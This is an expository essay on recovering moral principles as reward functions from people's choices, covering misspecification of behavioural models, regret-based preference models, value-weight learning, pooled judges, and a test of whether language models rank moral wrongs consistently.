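Whether old verdicts settle new ones depends partly on arithmetic. For a single decision, the expected reward of an act is the sum of the rewards for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the new probabilities are a combination of ones the observer has already seen, the new expected reward is the same combination of the old expected rewards, whichever reward function is true. For example, a 10 per cent chance of success is twice 50 per cent minus 90 per cent. The lifeguard who cares about results values the rescue at 2 when the chance of success is 50 per cent and at 8.4 when it is 90 per cent, so at 10 per cent its value must be 2 × 2 − 8.4 = −4.4.

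This calculation requires knowing how strong the lifeguard's preferences are, which an observer might infer from how often the lifeguard makes each choice if she knows the form of the noise. The calculation also magnifies errors if the observed odds are too similar, as with friends who overlook only one breach in a hundred.

Verdicts of right or wrong can be enough to determine the verdict at all odds when an act has only two possible outcomes and the alternative is to do nothing. Suppose a lifeguard says that a rescue is right when the chance of success is above 37.5 per cent and wrong when it is below. Success must then be good and failure bad, with failure 0.6 times as bad as success is good. Every reward function that fits these answers gives the same verdict at all odds. If a lifeguard would swim out both when failure was certain and when success was certain, those two answers would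 settle all the verdicts in between.

When there are more outcomes, or consequences unfold over time, an observer should set some cases aside as a test. She could fit reward functions to verdicts about familiar odds, then ask people about the new cases where the functions' predictions differ. If all the functions that fit make the same prediction and people's verdicts contradict it, something else is wrong, such as her list of outcomes or her model of how people judge.

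## What happens when the model of the chooser is wrong

A wrong model of how people judge can go unnoticed for a long time because it may still predict almost everything they do. Suppose a student does tedious exercises for 99 days to pass an exam on the hundredth. An observer who assumes that she never looks ahead will conclude that she enjoys the exercises, and will predict her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A second observer who knows about the exam but is slightly wrong about how the exercises help may make more mistakes. If we judged the two by their predictions alone, we would then prefer the first, who has misunderstood what the student wants.

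Most of the identifiability theorems assume that the observer knows the behavioural model exactly, while the no-free-lunch theorem concerns an observer who assumes nothing about the chooser. Real observers are between these extremes, with a model that is roughly right. Skalse and Abate ask how wrong such a model can be before the inferred reward function is also wrong.

### Which mistakes are harmless

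Let f(R) be the policy that the observer expects from a chooser with reward function R, and let g(R) be the policy that such a chooser actually follows. If the true reward function is R₁, the observer sees g(R₁) and looks for a reward function R₂ that would produce the same policy under her model, so that f(R₂) = g(R₁). Her model is robust to the misspecification if every such R₂ is equivalent to R₁. The definition also requires that such an R₂ exists for every R₁, and that she would infer a reward function equivalent to the true one if her model were correct.

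"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The table shows what Skalse and Abate prove about an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice.

| The observer's mistake | Does she still find the best policy? | Does she still rank all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β | Yes | Yes |
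| The pattern of lapses, if the chooser takes the best actions most often | Yes | Not in general |
| The discount factor | Not in general | Not in general |
| The transition probabilities | Not in general | Not in general |

The first row holds because a wrong β only rescales the reward. If Ruth's β is 2 but the observer thinks it is 1, the observer infers reward differences twice as large as the true ones but still ranks all policies as Ruth does. The mistake would matter if a committee added up the rewards inferred for its members, because a member whose judgments were twice as steady would get twice the weight.

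For the second row, suppose that guilt makes Ruth choose more carefully. Her β is 1 while a promise stands but 4 once she has broken it, so she makes amends 88 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that β is always 1 will infer that making amends is better than letting the matter lie by 2, when the true difference is 0.5. The observer will still conclude, correctly, that it is best to keep promises and make amends, but will rank the two flawed friends in the wrong order. Under Ruth's true rewards, the policy of the friend who never makes amends is better by 1, whereas under the inferred rewards, the policy of the friend who always breaks promises is better by 0.5.

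The other standard models are less robust to misspecification. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has to treat every action Ruth takes as one of the best, so a single lapse would suggest that breaking a promise is as good as keeping it. Skalse and Abate prove that this model is not robust to any misspecification. The two noisy models, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised, are not interchangeable either. An entropy-regularised chooser can take a worse action more often than a better one, for instance because the worse action leaves more room for variety later. An observer who mistakes this chooser for a Boltzmann-rational one may therefore get even the best policy wrong.

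### Measuring the distance between reward functions

As with ambiguity, a yes-or-no test does not show how serious a mistake is. Comparing the reward values directly would not help. Doubling every reward changes the values a lot but leaves the ranking of policies the same, while reversing the signs of some very small rewards hardly changes the values but reverses the ranking.

Skalse and Abate therefore standardise reward functions before comparing them. They remove the differences due to potential shaping and outcome redistribution, rescale what remains to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in reverse order. In the promise environment, it is 0 between Ruth and Owen and 1 between Ruth and Nora, who hates keeping promises. It is 0.56 between Ruth and Ines, who agree on the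 best policy but disagree about the flawed friends. Skalse and Abate prove that the worst-case loss from being guided by one reward function when the other is true is small if and only if the distance between them is small.

By this measure, mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities can be very serious. However small the mistake, the observer cannot guarantee any bound below 0.5 on the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one.

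### How a small error in the discount factor grows

Ruth's choices show that making amends is better for her than letting the matter lie by 0.5. Part of this advantage is immediate and part comes from having a standing promise at the next step. Let d be the difference between the immediate rewards of the two actions, and X the difference in value between a standing promise and a broken one. Then

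d + γX = 0.5.

An observer who believes that the discount factor is γ′ can choose any value for X and will infer that d = 0.5 − γ′X. If someone then uses the inferred rewards with the true discount factor, the advantage of making amends becomes

0.5 − γ′X + γX = 0.5 − (γ′ − γ)X.

Keeping a promise and making amends both lead to a standing promise, so X is the difference between their immediate rewards and stays the same in this calculation. If the true discount factor is 0.5 and the observer believes it is 0.6, the advantage disappears at X = 5, and for any larger X, leaving promises broken is optimal under the inferred rewards. If she believes it is 0.51, the advantage disappears at X = 50. Ruth's choices put no limit on X, so no error in the discount factor is small enough to rule this out. As X grows, the distance from Ruth's true reward function approaches 0.95 in both cases.

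The theorem describes the worst case, which is much less severe when the size of rewards is limited. If all rewards lie between −10 and 10, X cannot exceed about 14. An error of 0.01 then cannot change the recommendation, but an error of 0.1 still can.

The error also cancels if the observer plans with the same wrong discount factor she used for the inference, because the advantage of making amends is then 0.5 again. The observer could then give Ruth good advice about promises in familiar circumstances without knowing how much Ruth cares about the future. Skalse and Abate's test does not reflect this cancellation because it compares the true and inferred reward functions under the same discount factor, which is the right comparison for someone who wants to know what Ruth values.

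Moral cases that end with a single decision avoid the problem because there are no later outcomes to discount. The problem returns if readers imagine what happens next, because the observer would then have to know how much weight readers give to those later outcomes.

### Wrong beliefs about the odds

The lifeguard's choices at even odds fitted reward functions that disagreed at other odds. An observer who is wrong about the odds faces the same problem even if the environment never changes. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a grid. Suppose the grid is dry, so the agent always moves straight right when it tries to go right, and it does this because it likes to. The observer believes the grid is slippery, so that trying to go right is equally likely to move the agent straight right or along either of two diagonals. She could infer a reward of −1 for moving straight right and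 2 for each diagonal, and conclude that the agent dislikes moving straight right.

She could rule this out by assuming that rewards never depend on outcomes. Skalse and Abate confirm that their negative result about transition probabilities may no longer hold under such a restriction, provided the restriction is true of the chooser.

People act on the odds they believe in, so an observer needs to know what a person believes to interpret their moral judgments. Suppose a doctor refuses to give patients a new drug. The refusal may look like indifference to an observer who thinks the doctor knows the drug is safe, but it expresses concern for the patients if the doctor believes the drug often kills people. Asking about the doctor's beliefs would help the observer more than recording further refusals.

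### Choosers who reverse their plans

The standard models also assume that people discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate study other forms of discounting, especially hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Only exponential discounting guarantees that people's preferences between two future courses of action stay the same as time passes.

In their example, a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, exercise for −16, and then enjoy the benefits for 30. Going home at any point gives 0. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. After the person buys the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is now better.

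The person's behavior depends on how they deal with this reversal. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it. All three have the same reward function and discounting, so an observer who knew only these could not predict what each would do.

An observer who wrongly assumes exponential discounting can badly misread such people. Suppose a man has nine days to make an apology, which brings discomfort worth −10 on the day he makes it and relief worth 22 on the next. If he discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, apologising today is worth −10 + 22/2 = 1, while apologising tomorrow is worth −10/2 + 22/3 ≈ 2.3. If he is naive, he puts it off every day until the ninth, when he apologises because he can no longer wait. Someone who discounted exponentially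 and thought the apology worthwhile would have made it on the first day, so after a week the observer would be fairly sure that the man did not think he owed one.

The reward remains ambiguous even when the form of discounting is known. Skalse and Abate prove that, for naive and sophisticated choosers with Boltzmann noise, one free number remains for each state, much as with potential shaping. The corresponding changes in reward have no simple formula, but one can calculate them by working backwards from the end of the episode. Skalse and Abate have no exact description of the ambiguity for resolute choosers, whose action in a state may depend on when they reach it.

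This ambiguity is a problem when someone wants to use the rewards with a different form of discounting, for example to work out what the man would do if he were consistent. In almost any environment whose episodes must end, each reward function has another that predicts the same behaviour from a hyperbolic discounter but has different best policies for an exponential one. The only exception is an exponential discounter who shrinks rewards over the first step by the same factor as the hyperbolic discounter (0.5 when k = 1). Even then, the problem arises in some longer environments, because the two forms of discounting differ from the second step onwards.

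Before buying the membership, the gym-goer thinks it best to exercise, but afterwards thinks it best to go home. An observer who wants to help has to decide which view counts, and no reward function determines the answer. The same problem arises when a person thinks in advance that a duty is worth the sacrifice but changes their mind when it falls due.

### Judging outcomes or decisions

Another kind of mistake can arise when researchers ask people to compare episodes. The usual model assumes that people tend to prefer the episode with the larger sum of rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argue that this is often wrong. In one of their examples, one episode ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, while in the other a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first episode has the higher sum because the car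 has not yet hit the wall, but they expect most people to prefer the second.

They also prove that comparisons based on summed reward may fail to reveal the best policies even if people do answer in this way. They describe three settings in which this happens:

- People never make mistakes. Their answers then only rank the outcomes, which does not show whether a gamble is worth taking, as with the rescuer who could save one person or try to save three.
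- Episodes can end at different times. Adding a constant to every reward does not affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it can reverse the goal. An agent that gets −1 per step hurries to the exit, and one that gets 1 per step avoids it.
- Each segment has only one step. The answers then contain no information about the discount factor, which may determine the best policy.

This is consistent with the result that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward almost completely, because that result assumes that fragments of different lengths can be compared and that the discount factor is known.

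The alternative that Knox and colleagues propose is based on regret. The regret of a segment is the amount by which its actions fall short of the best ones:

regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a)),

where V*(s) is the value of the best action in state s and the sum runs over the steps of the segment. People are assumed to prefer the segment with less regret, with or without noise. The best actions have zero regret and all others have more, so a complete set of comparisons identifies the best actions in every state. This works even if the observer does not know the discount factor.

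However, regret reveals less about the reward function in other ways. For both Ruth and Owen, breaking a promise has a regret of 1.5, letting the matter lie has a regret of 0.5, and the other two actions have none. They would therefore give the same answer to every comparison based on regret, whereas comparisons based on summed reward can distinguish them.

An observer who mistakes one kind of answer for the other will make predictable errors. If Ruth and Owen answered by regret, an observer who assumed summed reward would infer rewards of 0 for keeping a promise and for making amends, −1.5 for breaking a promise and −0.5 for letting a broken one lie. These rewards yield the right policy in the original environment, but they make having a broken promise no worse than having a standing one. If Owen answered by summed reward instead, then 73 per cent of the time he would prefer the single step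 of breaking a promise to that of keeping it. An observer who assumed regret would wrongly conclude that breaking promises was his best policy.

Knox and colleagues also tested the models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants compared segments of a delivery game with a reward of 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for running into a sheep. Most steps had a reward of −1 or −2, depending on the road surface, while coins were worth 1 and roadblocks −1. The regret model predicted people's preferences better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies. This is good evidence about a game in which participants could learn the best moves, but weaker evidence about moral cases, where people often disagree about the best action.

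The difference between the models resembles the problem of moral luck. Suppose two equally drunk drivers go home, and one hits a child. People who judge outcomes will rate that driver's journey much worse, while people who judge decisions will rate both the same. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the design of the questions can influence which they choose. "Which journey went worse?" and "Which driver acted worse?" may therefore call for different models, and a researcher who asked only which journey people preferred would not know which model to use.

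### Framing, order and close calls

None of these papers applies its results to moral judgments, but some familiar features of moral judgment, such as framing effects, would violate the assumptions of the standard models. Suppose 70 per cent of a judge's answers favour a medical policy described as saving 200 of 600 patients, but only 40 per cent favour it when it is described as letting 400 die. A Boltzmann-rational judge would favour the policy equally often under both descriptions. If the observer uses the two descriptions equally often, 55 per cent of the answers favour the policy. If she uses the second three times as often as the first, only 47.5 per cent do, and she will infer that the judge opposes it.

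If the wording had changed only the size of the majority, the observer would still have found the better option, as the second row of the table shows. When the wording reverses the majority, she must decide which version to trust. She could fit all the answers by treating the two versions as different states, but then wording would be morally relevant under the inferred principle.

An observer faces a similar choice with order effects. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley may become less willing to divert one. The observer could randomise the order of the cases and treat the variation as noise. But the first case may have made the person notice something relevant about the second, in which case the later verdict is the better evidence. As with Alice's response to an argument, the observer cannot tell from the verdicts alone which interpretation is correct.

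A small error does more damage the closer the judge is to indifference. Suppose a change of wording lowers the log-odds of approval by 0.5. A judge who approved 82 per cent of the time will now approve 73 per cent, and the observer will still infer approval. But a judge who approved 55 per cent of the time will drop to 43 per cent, and the observer will infer disapproval.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this point. If small changes in reward produce only small changes in behaviour, as they do in both noisy models, then opposite reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour. Suppose one person assigns a reward of 0.01 to keeping a promise, another assigns −0.01, and both assign 0 to everything else. At β = 1, the first keeps 50.2 per cent of promises and the second 49.8 per cent. Excluding reward functions with very small values does not solve the problem, because potential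 shaping can make the values larger without making the person care more.

An observer can have more confidence in principles inferred from verdicts that people give firmly, however the question is worded. Philosophers often choose dilemmas because people feel torn about them, and in those cases a small mistake in the observer's model of how people judge could reverse the inferred principle.

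## What has been recovered from data on moral choices

Several research groups have fitted reward-like models to moral choices. Most of the choices came from simulated judges, because researchers who write a judge's principle themselves can check whether a method recovers it. Each study had to assume some link between principles and choices, and how much the study left undetermined about the principles depended largely on that assumption.

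### How much other people count

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) ask how a child who sees only a few, noisy examples of adults' decisions can learn general principles that cover people the child has never met. They call this gap between examples and principles the "poverty of the stimulus", a phrase from linguistics. In their model, a moral theory is a set of weights on other people's welfare, and the weights may differ for relatives, friends, members of one's own group and strangers. The child starts with a range of possible weights and comes to favour those that make the observed decisions likely.

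Suppose a child sees an aunt give up 2 units of welfare so that her brother gains 5, then sees her refuse to do the same for a stranger. If the aunt makes no mistakes, she gives her brother's welfare at least 0.4 times the weight of her own, and the stranger's at most 0.4 times. The child can learn this much from two decisions only because the child already has a short list of considerations to weigh. The child still can't tell whether the aunt helps her brother because he is a relative or because he has been kind to her. Nor can the child separate the weight on his welfare from the size of his benefit, since only their product affects her decision. If he gained 10 units instead of 5, a weight of 0.2 would be enough to explain her choice.

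Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also describe how people's weights change. For example, someone who grows fond of one outsider may come to value that person's whole group more. An observer who combined decisions from before and after such a change would be fitting one principle to decisions that came from two.

### What values mean and how much they weigh

In the aunt's case, the observer had to know how much each person gained. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try to learn this kind of information as well in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a list of named values, such as sustainability, and estimate what each value means in a particular setting and how much weight an agent gives it.

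Their method has two stages. In the first, experts compare two courses of action, τ and τ′, and report how much better one of them expresses a given value. The report is a number between 0 and 1,

y = exp(A(τ)) / (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′))),

where A(τ) measures how well τ expresses the value. This is the Boltzmann formula, but y is the reported size of a difference here, not the frequency of a choice. The experts therefore supply directly the cardinal information that other methods extract from people's mistakes. The researchers train a neural network to assign rewards whose totals reproduce these reports. They prove that a perfect fit gives the right total for every course of action in the data, up to one added constant, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them all.

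In the second stage, the researchers observe an agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for the separate values, so they only have to estimate the weights.

Their introductory example shows that a single choice constrains the weights only loosely. A route through a city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability takes the motorway, because its total is −5.4 and the city route's is −5.6. Any driver who gives efficiency less than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability would make the same choice.

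Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of simulated agent. The first were firefighters in a burning high-rise, whose noisy choices weighed professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at any cost). The method recovered their weights to within about 0.002, even when it used learned meanings of the two values instead of the true ones.

The second kind were drivers crossing part of Shanghai's road network, who cared about sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel times). They always took the best route by their own weights. The learned weights led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties, but were sometimes wrong. The table shows five of the ten drivers tested. The last column gives the share of randomly chosen pairs of trips that the learned weights ranked as the driver would.

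| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The second driver gives no weight to sustainability, but an observer would infer a weight of 15 per cent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights on speed and fuel can produce the same routes. Because fuel use and travel time are not exactly proportional, occasional mistakes like the firefighters' would probably have helped the observer tell the two weights apart.

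The wrong weights would matter if the roads changed. Suppose a new road is as comfortable as the old one and saves one unit of time but uses four extra units of fuel. The second driver would take it, but an observer using the learned weights would predict otherwise, because under those weights a unit of time is worth only about three units of fuel. The random pairs included many poor routes, so they tested the weights more than the drivers' own choices did, but they all came from the same network, where speed and fuel economy usually go together.

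### Many judges who share a principle

If one person's choices don't determine the weights, an observer might try to determine them by watching many people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021) studies people whose weights vary randomly around a shared set. Each person, or teacher, acts optimally by their own weights, and the observer wants to act well by the shared ones. Noothigattu and colleagues motivate this with an analogy from Rawls. Competent speakers share a grammar but make slips when tired or distracted, and people may similarly share moral rules that their conduct only approximates.

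The observer can do fairly well without finding the shared weights. Since the reward is a weighted sum of considerations, two policies that produce the same average amount of each consideration are equally good, whatever the weights. An observer who matches the teachers' averages will therefore do about as well as the average teacher. If the teachers' weights do not vary much, this is close to the best possible result. But the remaining gap may not shrink with more teachers, because the average includes their errors.

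Even the most popular choice may not show what the shared principle recommends. One of the paper's test cases, with a moral story added here, shows why. A hospital can spend its money in three ways, which score as follows on helping the worst-off patients and on helping as many patients as possible.

| Option | Helping the worst off | Helping the most patients | Value if both weights are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
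| Compromise | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Favour the worst off | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Favour numbers | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The shared principle gives both considerations a weight of 1, so the compromise is best. But if each teacher's two weights vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1, only about 35 per cent of teachers choose the compromise, and about 32 per cent choose each of the other two options. If the two negative scores were −0.5 instead of −1, the compromise would still be best, but only about 22 per cent would choose it.

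Noothigattu and colleagues show that an observer can often recover the best option in such cases by working out which shared weights would produce the observed percentages. In simulations with 500 teachers, their algorithm found the best option every time in many cases where that option was not the most popular. However, the observer must know how each option scores and how the teachers' weights vary. An observer who assumed little variation would interpret the same percentages differently.

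Even this method cannot work in some problems. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if the variation in each weight is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, there is a problem in which two shared principles recommend different options but lead the teachers to make the same mix of choices. In their construction, a third of the teachers choose each of three options under both principles, so data from more teachers would not help tell the principles apart.

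### Judges with different principles

This method also assumes that the judges share a principle. If they disagree, fitting one reward function to all their answers can produce a principle that nobody holds. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank a clinic above a well and a well above a school, while the other 40 per cent rank the well first, the school second and the clinic last. Their pairwise answers would be as follows.

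| | Against the clinic | Against the well | Against the school | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Well | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| School | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If each pair comes up equally often, the standard Boltzmann model of comparisons ranks the options by these averages, with the well first, the clinic second and the school third. Nobody has this ranking, and 60 per cent of people prefer the clinic to the well. Without the school, the same model would put the clinic first. Ranking by such averages is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) cites a general proof that models of this kind behave like the Borda count when they leave out something that affects people's preferences.

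Nowak therefore fits several principles at once. AllotNet is a model of how people decide who should get scarce humanitarian aid first. It contains eight sets of weights on the considerations at stake, including seven ethical criteria. Each person's score for an option is a mixture of the eight,

u(a) = Σ g_k (x_a · B_k),

plus a small correction. Here x_a lists the features of option a, B_k is the kth set of weights, and g_k is the share of that set in the person's mixture. The shares depend on information about the person, such as language, country and how quickly they answer. People then choose between options with Boltzmann noise.

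To test the model, Nowak simulated a population with eight planted groups of judges and generated about 98 million usable choices. During training, the model had no access to the groups or their weights. It recovered the overall order of importance of the seven criteria exactly. Its division of people into groups had an adjusted Rand index of 0.67, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance. It also traced a planted bias towards people's own group to just one of the eight sets of weights.

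The model predicted only 70.6 per cent of choices, because the simulated judges chose noisily. It was tested on held-out choices from the same population, not on new kinds of dilemma. Nowak writes, "Identifiability, not discovery, is the scientific claim available today." The simulated judges scored options by adding up weighted criteria, just as the model assumes, and the model had eight sets of weights, matching the number of groups to be found. Weaker differences between groups might be impossible to recover even from this much data.

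The simulation's design may also have made people easier to sort. Nowak gave each planted group its own principle and its own habits, including how carefully its members answered and how often they skipped questions. The model used answering times and skipped questions to assign people to groups. Real judges with different principles may have the same habits, which would make them harder to sort.

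The test also did not address the ambiguity between how much people care and how carefully they choose, because Nowak compared only the order and proportions of the recovered and planted weights, which stay the same if every weight doubles.

So far there are no human results. Only 12 people gave answers, all while testing the questionnaire before its launch, and Nowak excluded their answers from the analysis. The real study should produce several thousand comparisons in each part of its sample, far fewer than the simulation did. The seven criteria will remain secret until August 2030 so that knowing them does not influence participants.

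### Whether there is a ranking to recover

All these methods assume that the judge has some stable principle or mixture of principles. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a minimal version of this assumption on five language models. They showed each model two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, which makes 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, this gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model, or 60 sets in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so sampling error did not affect the results.

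If a judge ranks the wrongs, their judgments must be transitive. For example, if they judge disloyalty worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than disrespect, they must also judge disloyalty worse than disrespect. The table shows how many sets met three versions of this requirement.

| Requirement | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The more probable answers all agree with one ranking | 36 |
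| They do so with a probability of at least 90 per cent each | 8 |
| The probabilities could come from a judge who switches between several rankings | 13 |

A Boltzmann-rational judge who gave each of the seven wrongs a fixed score would, by definition, meet the requirements in both the first and third results. At least 47 of the 60 sets therefore cannot come exactly from any such scores. These sets have no true fixed scores for reward inference to identify, though some scores might fit them approximately.

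Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of them, violating physical care went from the worst wrong to the second least bad. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For three of these four, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking in any single set, just as the pooled principle in the example of the clinic and the well fitted none of its sources.

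The test covered only models from early 2026 or before, and they answered without the reasoning steps that might have made their answers more consistent. Human raters also judged the violations of physical care more serious than those of loyalty at every level, so the averaged ranking may partly reflect the examples rather than the principles.

People may do better, since Wasson and colleagues cite earlier research that found transitive moral judgments in humans, although the order and wording of questions affect people too. Flanigan and Si cite studies by Boerstler and colleagues (2024) and Keswani and colleagues (2025), who have both worked on kidney allocation, as evidence that people can find pairwise comparisons difficult and answer them inconsistently or with little confidence. Some of this difficulty and inconsistency may arise because people have concerns about a whole rule, which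 single comparisons do not capture.

Some inconsistency may also come from a change of mind. If someone always gave the kidney to the younger patient in January and always to the older one in June, an observer who pooled the answers would infer indifference. Repeating the questions within each month would show that the person held a firm view in both months.

### Testing rival principles on new cases

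In the simulations, researchers could recover principles from choices when they had the right list of considerations, the right way of combining them, and knew what form the errors in the choices took. These studies do not show how often human judgments meet those conditions.

Nowak also trained a version of AllotNet that stored most of its numbers less precisely, and the results are further evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee the right principle. This version predicted 70.2 per cent of choices, almost as many as the original, but its adjusted Rand index for the planted groups fell from 0.67 to 0.61. With real people there are no planted groups to check, so a researcher would have seen only the small difference in predictions.

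Large datasets on real people already exist. Noothigattu and colleagues mention an earlier system for deciding ethical dilemmas that used data from 1.3 million people. But none of the studies described here takes rival principles that fit the same human judgments equally well and compares them on new cases where they disagree.

Noothigattu and colleagues provide part of the method for single-decision problems. After finding weights that reproduce the observed choices, they search for other weights that reproduce them equally well but make a different option best. If there are none, the data determine which option is best. The same kind of search could find new cases where weights that fit the data equally well imply different best options.

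In kidney allocation, for instance, younger patients usually stand to gain more years of life. A principle that favours the young and one that favours the greatest gain would therefore lead to the same choice in most ordinary cases, much as speed and fuel economy did for the drivers. Under either principle, a 30-year-old who would gain 20 years would get the kidney over a 60-year-old who would gain 10. If the 30-year-old would gain only 5, the kidney would still go to the 30-year-old under the first principle, but to the 60-year-old under the second.

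Researchers would also have to repeat some questions to find out how accurately any model could predict people's answers. If people gave the same answer twice 82 per cent of the time, and were equally consistent on every question, the best possible model would predict 90 per cent of their answers (since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Two principles that each predicted 89 per cent would then both be close to that limit, and researchers could only tell them apart by testing new cases.

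Nowak's planned human study would supply some of this. It will vary how each dilemma is presented without changing the numbers, which should show how much people's answers depend on presentation. Nowak also intends to compare AllotNet with a simpler statistical model on the same judgments, under rules fixed in advance. Both models can produce weights for the same considerations. If they predict equally well but their weights differ, researchers could use the difference to choose the next dilemmas.
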